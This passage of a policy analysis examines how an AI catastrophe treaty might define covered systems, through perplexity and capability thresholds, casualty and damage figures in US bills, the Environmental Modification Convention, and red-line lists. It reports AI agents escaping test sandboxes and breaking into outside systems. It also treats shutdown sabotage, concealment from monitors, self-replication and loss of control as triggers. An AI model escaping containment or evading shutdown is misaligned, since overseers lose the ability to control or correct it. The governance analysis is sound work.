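| Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

Model Y has a perplexity of 2, which means that its average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Model X has a perplexity of 2.8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on perplexity is a minimum that developers agree to stay above or at.

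OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on part of its own code. The results were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to the summary in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). That uncertainty is the best argument for the measure, because a limit on general ability might cover a danger nobody has thought of, which a treaty that names biological and cyber skills will miss.

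Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A log-perplexity of 0.70 also does not show how capable a model is relative to a person, which is what the post aims to limit.

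Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned of drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's worries. One is that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own difficulties in making models behave as intended. The other is that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

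Loss does not fully measure what a model can do. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), puts that loss at 0.902 to 0.904. It adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

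More recently the two measures have diverged in the other direction. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Capability indices show no similar acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

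Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave uncontrolled. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. The result may not apply to closed models, and the estimate may also be too low if a limit pushes companies towards reinforcement learning.

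Developers could also game a limit based on perplexity. Suppose −ln *p* adds up to 120 over a passage. If the developer's software divides the passage into 120 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.00. If it uses 160 shorter tokens, the figure is 0.75, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Inspectors can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but deliberate sabotage is harder to correct. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

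Perplexity is still useful to a treaty as a second proxy beside compute. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it much better than compute alone because it reflects gains from more efficient training. An inspector could also measure it without clever prompting, given access to the model before reinforcement learning and text that no developer had trained on. As the only threshold, however, it would have missed the gains that took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3.

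### What tests can prove

Tests of particular abilities measure the danger more directly, but they can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Results depend on the model's tools, the prompts it receives and the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts to break into a system, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100). For this sort of reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) assesses the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. A treaty that names only "models" would leave unclear which tools inspectors should include in their tests.

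Evaluations are not keeping up with model capabilities. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policy expected them to play. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the same METR update distinguished tasks that a computer can check from those that need judgement. This distinction matters for a treaty because a computer can confirm that a model has broken into a server, but nobody can safely confirm that a new pathogen works, so biological tests have to rely on substitutes such as simulated tasks for novices.

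Inspectors would also need access that companies are reluctant to give. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic would be less willing to show such evidence to a rival government, which would also be less likely to accept conclusions without it.

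The other main disadvantage is timing. Developers cannot reliably predict which skills a model will acquire, even though they can forecast roughly how well it will predict text. A regulator therefore cannot refuse permission to train a model in advance, as it could under a compute threshold. It can require tests at intervals during training, but by the time a model fails one, its weights exist and someone could steal them.

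### The five test cases

A capability threshold covers B, the small distilled model, and D, the merged one, if they have the forbidden skill, even though B needed little training and D none. Most compute thresholds miss both. But a capability threshold depends on testing, and if the treaty requires tests only above a certain amount of compute, nobody will test either model. Requiring tests of every model would put the duty on thousands of developers. Open weights partly solve this problem, since inspectors can download and test those models without the developer's cooperation. The EU's relative definition is less effective at covering B, because 5 × 10^23 FLOP is too little to trigger its presumption and B's developer could point out that A is better overall.

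Whether a definition covers C depends on its wording. The EU's definition leaves C out because it is not a general-purpose model, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be meaningless. An absolute threshold for biological design would cover it. The threshold quoted by the Frontier Model Forum might not, because C cannot hold a conversation and so may be of little help to people with only basic technical backgrounds, though an expert could do far more with it.

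A's record of harmless use would not exclude it from any of these definitions. The EU would presume that A is covered unless its developer showed that it lagged behind the most advanced models. That might be easy to show in a few years, even if A's abilities had not changed.

For E, the escape itself is evidence, because an agent that has broken out of its test environment and entered an outside system has shown what it can do in real conditions, which a laboratory test can only approximate. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent similarly escaped a training sandbox. A treaty could require a full evaluation after such an escape, whatever the model scored before. Inspectors would then have to establish whether the agent was unusually skilled or the sandbox unusually weak.

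## Defining the risk by the scale of harm

Compute and capability are both proxies for the deaths and destruction that a catastrophe treaty exists to prevent. Drafters could instead use a harm trigger, such as "an incident that kills more than 1,000 people". Governments that disagree about how much compute is dangerous, or about whose tests to trust, would still agree that such an incident is a disaster. The trigger would also still apply if chips or training methods changed, and a developer couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently or by doing badly in a test.

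American legislators already treat harm figures as more durable than compute thresholds. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), enacted in September 2025, requires a state department to review the law's compute-based definition of "frontier model" every year from 2027, but not its definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on deaths and dollars. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, would let an official raise its compute and revenue thresholds but not its harm figures.

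### SB 53, phrase by phrase

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These thresholds apply to possible future harm, so a developer has duties before any harm occurs.

SB 53 does not define "material," so it leaves open how likely a harm must be to count. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a plague that kills a million people, and another has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that kills 60. The expected deaths are 1 and 6, though many people would worry more about the plague. The law does not settle whether either risk counts. It requires large developers to set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so in practice the definition is about as precise as each company makes it.

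The risk can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This wording covers models a company keeps for itself. Storage matters because thieves could copy the weights. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which raises a separate question of causation.

The law counts a serious injury the same as a death toward its threshold of 50 people, and does not define "serious". That threshold is low for a treaty on catastrophe, since a single airliner can carry more people. The damage threshold is an alternative to the casualty threshold and covers both tangible and intangible property, so erased data could count as well as burnt buildings. Lost output is harder to include. If an attack cut off a region's electricity for a week without breaking anything, businesses might lose several billion dollars, but a lawyer could still argue that the property damage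 was close to zero.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model through every step arguably falls outside this list, however much damage it causes.

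SB 53 excludes risks from three sources: information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a foundation model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The law's harm definition applies only to frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It therefore excludes catastrophic harm from models below that threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law.

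These weaknesses matter little in SB 53 because the duties are light. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. No developer needs permission to train or release a model, so a company and the state can disagree about whether a risk is "material" without halting either. If a treaty used the same phrase to trigger a ban, the same disagreement would lead one government to accuse another of breaking the treaty.

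### How the figures spread

New York's RAISE Act of 2025 originally covered harms to 100 or more people, a higher number than California's, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) replaced this with California's definition almost word for word, and AI Law Wiki dates the governor's signature to 27 March. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

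The 50-death threshold seems to have come from bargaining. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the threshold fell from 100 deaths to 50 in the final text of SB 53, which the other states then copied. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had used "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. The legislative findings in California and New York don't explain why 50 is the right figure. Agreement among three states still helps a negotiator by giving other governments a number to start from, but it isn't evidence that harm becomes catastrophic just above 50 deaths.

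The FRONTIER Act keeps both figures but changes some of the wording. Its first kind of conduct includes help with a "cyber weapon", which would probably cover the hacker whom SB 53 misses. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so an inspector would compare the model's answer with what anyone can find instead of judging its expertise. Like New York's law, it excludes a fall in the value of shares, which could otherwise count as a catastrophe after a bad week on the stock market.

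The bill also defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition can work within one country, where the same legislature answers to those who benefit and those who might be harmed. It is much harder to defend in a treaty, because a model's benefits might go mostly to the state that built it, while a pandemic it helped cause would reach everyone.

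### The Anthropic draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill uses California's figures for a stronger measure, blocking a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could do this only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

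Some of the criticism concerned the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the bill let companies dictate acceptable body counts. Any numerical threshold invites this objection, and the usual answer is that other laws deal with smaller disasters. That answer works for SB 53, which leaves other authorities' powers intact, but less well for Anthropic's draft, which would bar a federal agency from suspending a model that threatened 49 people.

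The word "imminent" matters more than the figure. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen may pose no imminent risk on the day of its release, because nobody has tried yet. If the developer publishes the weights, the risk becomes imminent only when some group starts work, and by then a court order cannot recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word, but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present for years before any disaster, so this definition removes most of what "imminent" normally requires. For treaty drafters who want to act early, much depends on whether "imminent" describes the risk or the harm.

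Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also objected to the procedure. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Anthropic argues that the power should be narrow because governments can abuse a broad one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, it called for authority to block dangerous models through rules designed to prevent government overreach. After the leak, the company promised to revise the passage overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures better than those in the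 FRONTIER Act.

### A bill that waits for an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and carried out a break-in (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

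The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the department may issue an order only if it determines that a covered incident "has occurred", but it also covers incidents that hurt no one. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

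An order would take effect at once. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Under the Anthropic draft, by contrast, the government has to win in court before it can stop anything. The bill's fast procedure is workable partly because the bill requires proof of something that has already happened, which is easier to establish than a forecast.

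| Text | Casualties | Damage | What must exist | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion, property | Foreseeable and material risk | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE as amended, New York | Same | Same | Same | Similar; reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same | Same | Same | Similar; reports within 72 hours; independent audits |
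| FRONTIER Act, federal bill | Same | Same | Same | Published framework; audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers |
| Anthropic draft | Same | More than $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Court may block the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act, federal bill | At least 10 deaths | At least $100 million, economic | Incident that has occurred, with this harm or with listed behaviour | Order to restrict or shut down |

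### The Environmental Modification Convention

States have put a harm threshold into an arms control treaty before. The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in 1977, after the United States had seeded clouds to wash out supply routes during the Vietnam War. It bans hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, such as steering storms or setting off earthquakes, if the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

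The text of the convention does not define those three words. The negotiators agreed on measures for them in a separate understanding, which they attached to the record of the talks:

- "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres
- "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season
- "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets

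Any one of the three is enough. The understanding also lists phenomena, including tsunamis and changes in weather patterns, and treats each as reasonably likely to pass the threshold if a state causes it with hostile intent. A state could therefore complain about an artificial tsunami without waiting to measure the flooded area. An AI treaty could likewise list events that count as catastrophic without anyone having to count the deaths, such as the release of an engineered pathogen that spreads between people.

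The measures in square kilometres and months have needed no adjustment in half a century. The definition of "severe" is much weaker, since "serious or significant" is hardly more exact than the word itself. Turkey declared that all three terms needed clearer definition and that it would interpret them for itself until they had one. If several parties to an AI treaty did the same, the treaty's scope would differ between them.

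Mexico and other critics objected to having any threshold. They argued that a treaty banning only environmental warfare with large effects seems to permit the rest, and may encourage states to develop techniques that they promise to use only on a small scale. Supporters answered that a ban on every trivial use would be impossible to police. The objection is stronger for weapons than for AI systems, because small artificial earthquakes have almost no legitimate use, whereas a treaty that covered AI systems with no catastrophic potential would cover most of the software industry. Stating that the treaty does not authorise anything below its threshold would address the implied permission, but not the temptation to stay just below the threshold.

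Treaties can also set different thresholds for the same words. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects the environment from "widespread, long-term and severe" damage in war. The protocol requires all three conditions to be met, and negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. Drafters who borrow "catastrophic" or "severe" from another text should therefore set their own threshold for it.

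No party has lodged a formal complaint under the Environmental Modification Convention, so nobody has tested its threshold in a dispute. The lack of complaints may be because states obeyed the ban, or because they had little military use for changing the weather.

### Acting before the harm or after it

A harm definition that covers a future event, like SB 53's, still requires evidence that the event may happen. That evidence will be test results, the size of a training run, or signs that someone intends an attack. Treaty parties must therefore either act on these proxies before harm occurs, using the harm definition to explain what the proxies are for, or wait for harm that inspectors can count.

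Proxies produce many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 10,000 models over a decade, and 10 of them would each cause one catastrophe if nobody intervened. A broad proxy catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while a strict proxy catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent. Auditing a harmless model wastes $5 million and banning one wastes $500 million. Either measure stops a dangerous model from doing harm.

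| Rule | Catastrophes prevented | Catastrophes missed | Harmless models flagged | Wasted cost per catastrophe prevented: audit | Wasted cost per catastrophe prevented: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad proxy | 9 | 1 | 500 | $280 million | $28 billion |
| Strict proxy | 6 | 4 | 100 | $83 million | $8.3 billion |
| Wait for harm | 0 | 10 | 0 | – | – |

Under the broad proxy, only 9 of the 509 flagged models are dangerous, or about 1 in 57. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the duty the treaty imposes and the size of the disaster. If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the minimum in SB 53, audits are worth their cost under either proxy, but bans are not. If it is a pandemic that costs trillions, even a ban based on the broad proxy pays for itself many times over. California's thresholds can therefore support a duty to test and report, but a treaty that bans models based on a proxy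 needs a threshold far higher than California's 51 deaths.

The calculation depends on rates that nobody knows. Inspectors could measure how often a test flags harmless models, but they could learn how often it misses dangerous ones only from catastrophes, and there have been too few to estimate a rate. Two governments will want different treaties if one thinks 1 model in 10,000 is dangerous and the other thinks 1 in 100 is, even if they agree on every other number.

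Waiting for actual harm is attractive only because it avoids false alarms, and it means the treaty cannot prevent the first catastrophe. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, after which engineers can restore the systems and patch the flaw, but not for an engineered pathogen that has begun to spread or an AI system that its operators have permanently lost the power to stop. After human extinction, no institution would be left to apply the rule. Even after a smaller disaster, the cause can stay in doubt for a long time. Governments still dispute how the Covid-19 pandemic began, and a treaty that required proof of an AI's part in a similar outbreak might not apply for years.

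Actual harm is still a good trigger for duties that make sense after the harm has occurred. The clearest example is incident reporting, provided that the threshold is much lower than the one for catastrophe. CSIS notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or serious harm to one person, and that its code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. SB 53 likewise requires developers to report a loss of control that injures one person, although it defines catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people. Small accidents are far more common than disasters, and aviation regulators have long used them to find faults before they cause a crash.

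Liability also arises only after harm occurs, but legislators can use a harm threshold either to impose liability or to limit it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill, would protect a developer from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for $1 billion in damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published the required safety documents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill. Under its wording, a developer whose model killed 100 people might be protected, but one whose model killed 99 would not. Treaty negotiators should therefore decide what happens above a harm threshold before they debate where to set it.

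The third use is to trigger emergency powers. After one disaster, other copies of the same model may still be running, and a government that can shut them down may prevent a second. The AI Kill Switch Act makes such a power less dependent on deaths by letting certain warning behaviour trigger it too. This allows a shutdown before the harm if the behaviour appears early enough, but even a fast procedure will be too late if the behaviour and the harm occur at the same moment.

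### Moving these clauses into a treaty

The limit to a single incident would be the first part of the definition to cause problems. A model that helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but no single theft would come near the threshold. If an attack killed 30 people in each of two countries, each government could call it a separate incident. A treaty could add together events within a set period, such as a year, if they involved the same model and resulted from the same flaw or campaign. Without this requirement, the total would soon include ordinary accidents, and a medical chatbot could be classed as catastrophic because of scattered mistakes across the world.

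A threshold in dollars has other problems. With inflation at 3 per cent, $1 billion will buy in twenty years what about $554 million buys today, so the threshold falls by almost half in real terms without anyone deciding to lower it. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to consider inflation when they review its revenue thresholds, but not for the $1 billion threshold. That sum is negligible in the American economy but roughly a year's output for Samoa. Because buildings and equipment cost less in poor countries, the same physical destruction might reach the threshold in California but not in Malawi.

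A monetary threshold for harm could follow the 1999 Montreal Convention on airline liability, which states its limits in special drawing rights, a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies, and provides for a review against inflation every five years. This would keep the threshold's value steady but would not make it fair between rich and poor states. Drafters could add an alternative measure, such as damage above a set share of the affected country's annual output. They could also leave money out and rely on deaths, but the definition would then exclude an attack that ruins a banking system without killing anyone.

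SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity would do the most damage in a treaty. It makes sense in California, since an American state has very limited power to regulate the federal government. The FRONTIER Act copies it, although Congress does have that power. In a treaty, it would exempt the lawful activity of each party's government, and each government largely decides what is lawful under its own law. A military programme to build AI-designed pathogens could then fall outside the treaty if a national statute allowed it. The Environmental Modification Convention, by contrast, directly restricts what governments and their armed forces do. States may insist on some exception for defence, but they should have to negotiate it openly rather than adopt it as part of a borrowed definition.

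A smaller problem is that SB 53 refers to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it. Criminal codes differ between countries, so the treaty would have to describe the acts themselves.

### The five test cases

Under SB 53, A counts as a frontier model, so its developer, if large enough, would have to assess the risk and publish a summary. The Anthropic draft would leave A alone unless a disaster was imminent, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an order until an incident had occurred.

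The compute threshold keeps B and C, and probably D, outside all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, however much harm they threaten. A treaty that used the harm figures without a compute threshold would cover B, C and D equally, but somebody would have to foresee the risk, which again depends on testing. If the treaty instead waited for actual harm, an outbreak caused with C would qualify, but inspectors wouldn't learn of C until the outbreak was under way.

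California's reporting rule for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and E injured nobody. The agent's developer would therefore have to report the escape only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement and would probably cover E.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, E could justify a shutdown order, but the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and E began inside a test. The agent's developer could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. That reading would exempt much the same kind of event that prompted the bill. The government's better argument is that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. A treaty could avoid the dispute by stating in its definition that a test ends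 when the system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

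## Listing prohibited uses and systems

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk combines casualty figures with a short list of dangerous conduct. A treaty could drop the figures and prohibit the conduct on such a list.

The main advantage of a list is that states can agree on what to prohibit without agreeing on why. One government may fear that an AI system will escape its operators, while another worries only about terrorists. Both can still promise never to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, without accepting each other's tests or a compute threshold. The American and Chinese presidents set a precedent in 2024 by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although their governments agreed on little else about AI. A list also leaves anything not on it lawful, so a company that makes translation software can easily see that the treaty does not apply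 to it.

### Two proposed lists

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organisers call these the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They give ten examples but endorse none, leaving the wording to scientists and diplomats. By early December 2026 governments had issued several declarations but had not agreed on a list.

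Some of the ten examples would suit a catastrophe treaty, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction. Others, including bans on chatbots that pass as human, on social scoring and on sexual images of children, address serious harms but belong in other laws. A negotiator who wants a narrow treaty will find it awkward to oppose any of these bans, so a list is likely to grow during the talks.

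The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (July 2026) has a shorter list. It proposes a global compact limited to the four most severe risks: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. States would be free to regulate the rest of AI themselves. The compute band described earlier would identify the systems to examine for these risks. An article republished by GCSP calls these four the risks "nobody disputes" and finds them in laws, guidance and safety frameworks from China, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, South Korea, the EU and India. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report that the same six subjects came up in all of their workshops. Four match the Strategic Foresight Group's list, and the other two are autonomous weapons and children's safety.

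This is evidence that governments and experts worry about similar things. It is weaker evidence that states would ban them, because the workshops probably attracted people who already favoured red lines, and a government can mention a risk in its guidance without wanting a treaty on it.

### How narrow the four items are

Biological and chemical weapons are the easiest item to define, because two conventions already prohibit the weapons themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses the word "facilitate" in its example, and that word is harder to define. A textbook also facilitates weapons development, so drafters would have to specify how much help counts.

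The cyber item is broad enough to cover defensive work. In the summary published by ICT4Peace, it includes "autonomous vulnerability discovery", which defenders also use to find flaws to repair. The *Global Call* proposes banning the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and its examples include finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Under that wording, a system's legal status would depend on how quickly other people patched their software. A ban on attacking power grids, hospitals and similar targets would be narrower, and its scope would not depend on patching speed.

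Mass manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. ICT4Peace describes coordinated influence campaigns that could undermine democratic processes, distort public information and weaken social trust. Inspectors cannot measure a loss of trust the way they can count deaths, and they would struggle to attribute it to one AI system. States also disagree about which speech is legitimate. A government could call an opposition party's online campaign manipulation and claim the treaty required it to shut the campaign down.

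The *Global Call* tries to narrow this item by requiring that a system be demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and be used to manipulate large populations simultaneously. If a health ministry used such a system to send 50 million people personal messages in favour of vaccination, the campaign's legality would depend on whether it counted as manipulation, which nobody has defined. The *Global Call*'s wording also refers to threats to "social stability", a phrase that an authoritarian government could apply to almost any protest.

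Drafters would do better to leave general persuasion out of a catastrophe treaty. They could still prohibit uses that could plausibly lead to mass death, such as using AI to forge military orders or warnings of attack during a nuclear crisis. States that want rules on election interference could negotiate them separately.

Loss of control belongs on the list at least as much as anything else, but GCSP concedes that it is the most debated of the four and the hardest to define. Even a specific version of it can produce contradictory findings. One of the examples in the *Global Call* is a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. According to *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could do this. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested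 the same models and concluded that none could. Rival governments could disagree in the same way.

### Banning a use or banning a system

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons restricts a use, so it applies equally to a huge model and a simple program from the 1980s, and better training methods cannot make it obsolete. It does not restrict the underlying technology, and only the few states with nuclear weapons have to change anything. However, the ban is hard to verify, because no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command system. A state could also comply with the wording while defeating its purpose. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and an officer has four minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but nobody has time to check the evidence. ICT4Peace lists this use of AI in early warning as a cyber risk.

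Bans on particular uses depend on someone being able to obey them. They do little against a terrorist with a downloaded model, and they do not fit a system that acts against its operators' wishes, since nobody has chosen to use it that way. To address these dangers, drafters may want to prohibit the system itself, before anyone can steal it or lose control of it. They would then have to describe a class of systems, which raises the same problems as compute and capability thresholds.

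The *Global Call* distinguishes between uses and behaviours, but some of its examples of behaviours are bans on building certain systems. One would prohibit developing any system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control over it. Read literally, this might cover every open-weight model, because nobody can switch off all the downloaded copies.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

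The most ambitious proposed ban on a kind of system is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project had "strong public buy-in".

Supporters of the ban point out that many leading developers openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The statement warns that people could lose their livelihoods, their freedom and control over their future, or that humanity could even go extinct. Supporters argue that the ban has to apply before such a system exists, because rules about how people may use it could be worthless once it is more capable than the people supervising it. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological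 cage* that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, adds that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Supporters also stress how much would remain legal, since the statement welcomes AI tools for health and prosperity.

The definition is less developed than the argument. In the statement, superintelligence can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The organisers' press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, requires it to outperform all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. If states agreed on a list of 1,000 tasks, a system that beat every human at 600 of them would be superintelligent according to the press release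 but not the statement. Neither text explains who would choose the tasks. A list full of mathematics and programming problems would bring the ban into force much earlier than one that included running a company or raising money.

The signatories want to ban development, but inspectors could confirm that a system met the definition only after someone had built it. A treaty would need an earlier sign of what a developer was building, such as the training compute that MIRI's draft relies on.

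The treaty would also have to define the conditions for lifting the ban. The press release cites an American poll in which 64 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A later poll might find the opposite in one country but not in another, so the treaty would have to specify whose "buy-in" counts. These omissions are understandable in a short public appeal, but a drafter could not copy the statement's wording into a treaty unchanged.

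### How the United States redefined the word

The word "superintelligence" has caused problems since September 2026. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Bello quotes the order's definition, under which the new term means the technologies and systems "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'", so it covers even spam filters.

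Bello objects that if "superintelligence" already covers everything, officials can no longer use it to single out systems powerful enough to need extra monitoring, and they have no stronger word to replace it. Researchers had used the word for a level that current systems have not reached. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, describes superintelligence as "smarter than humans across the board".

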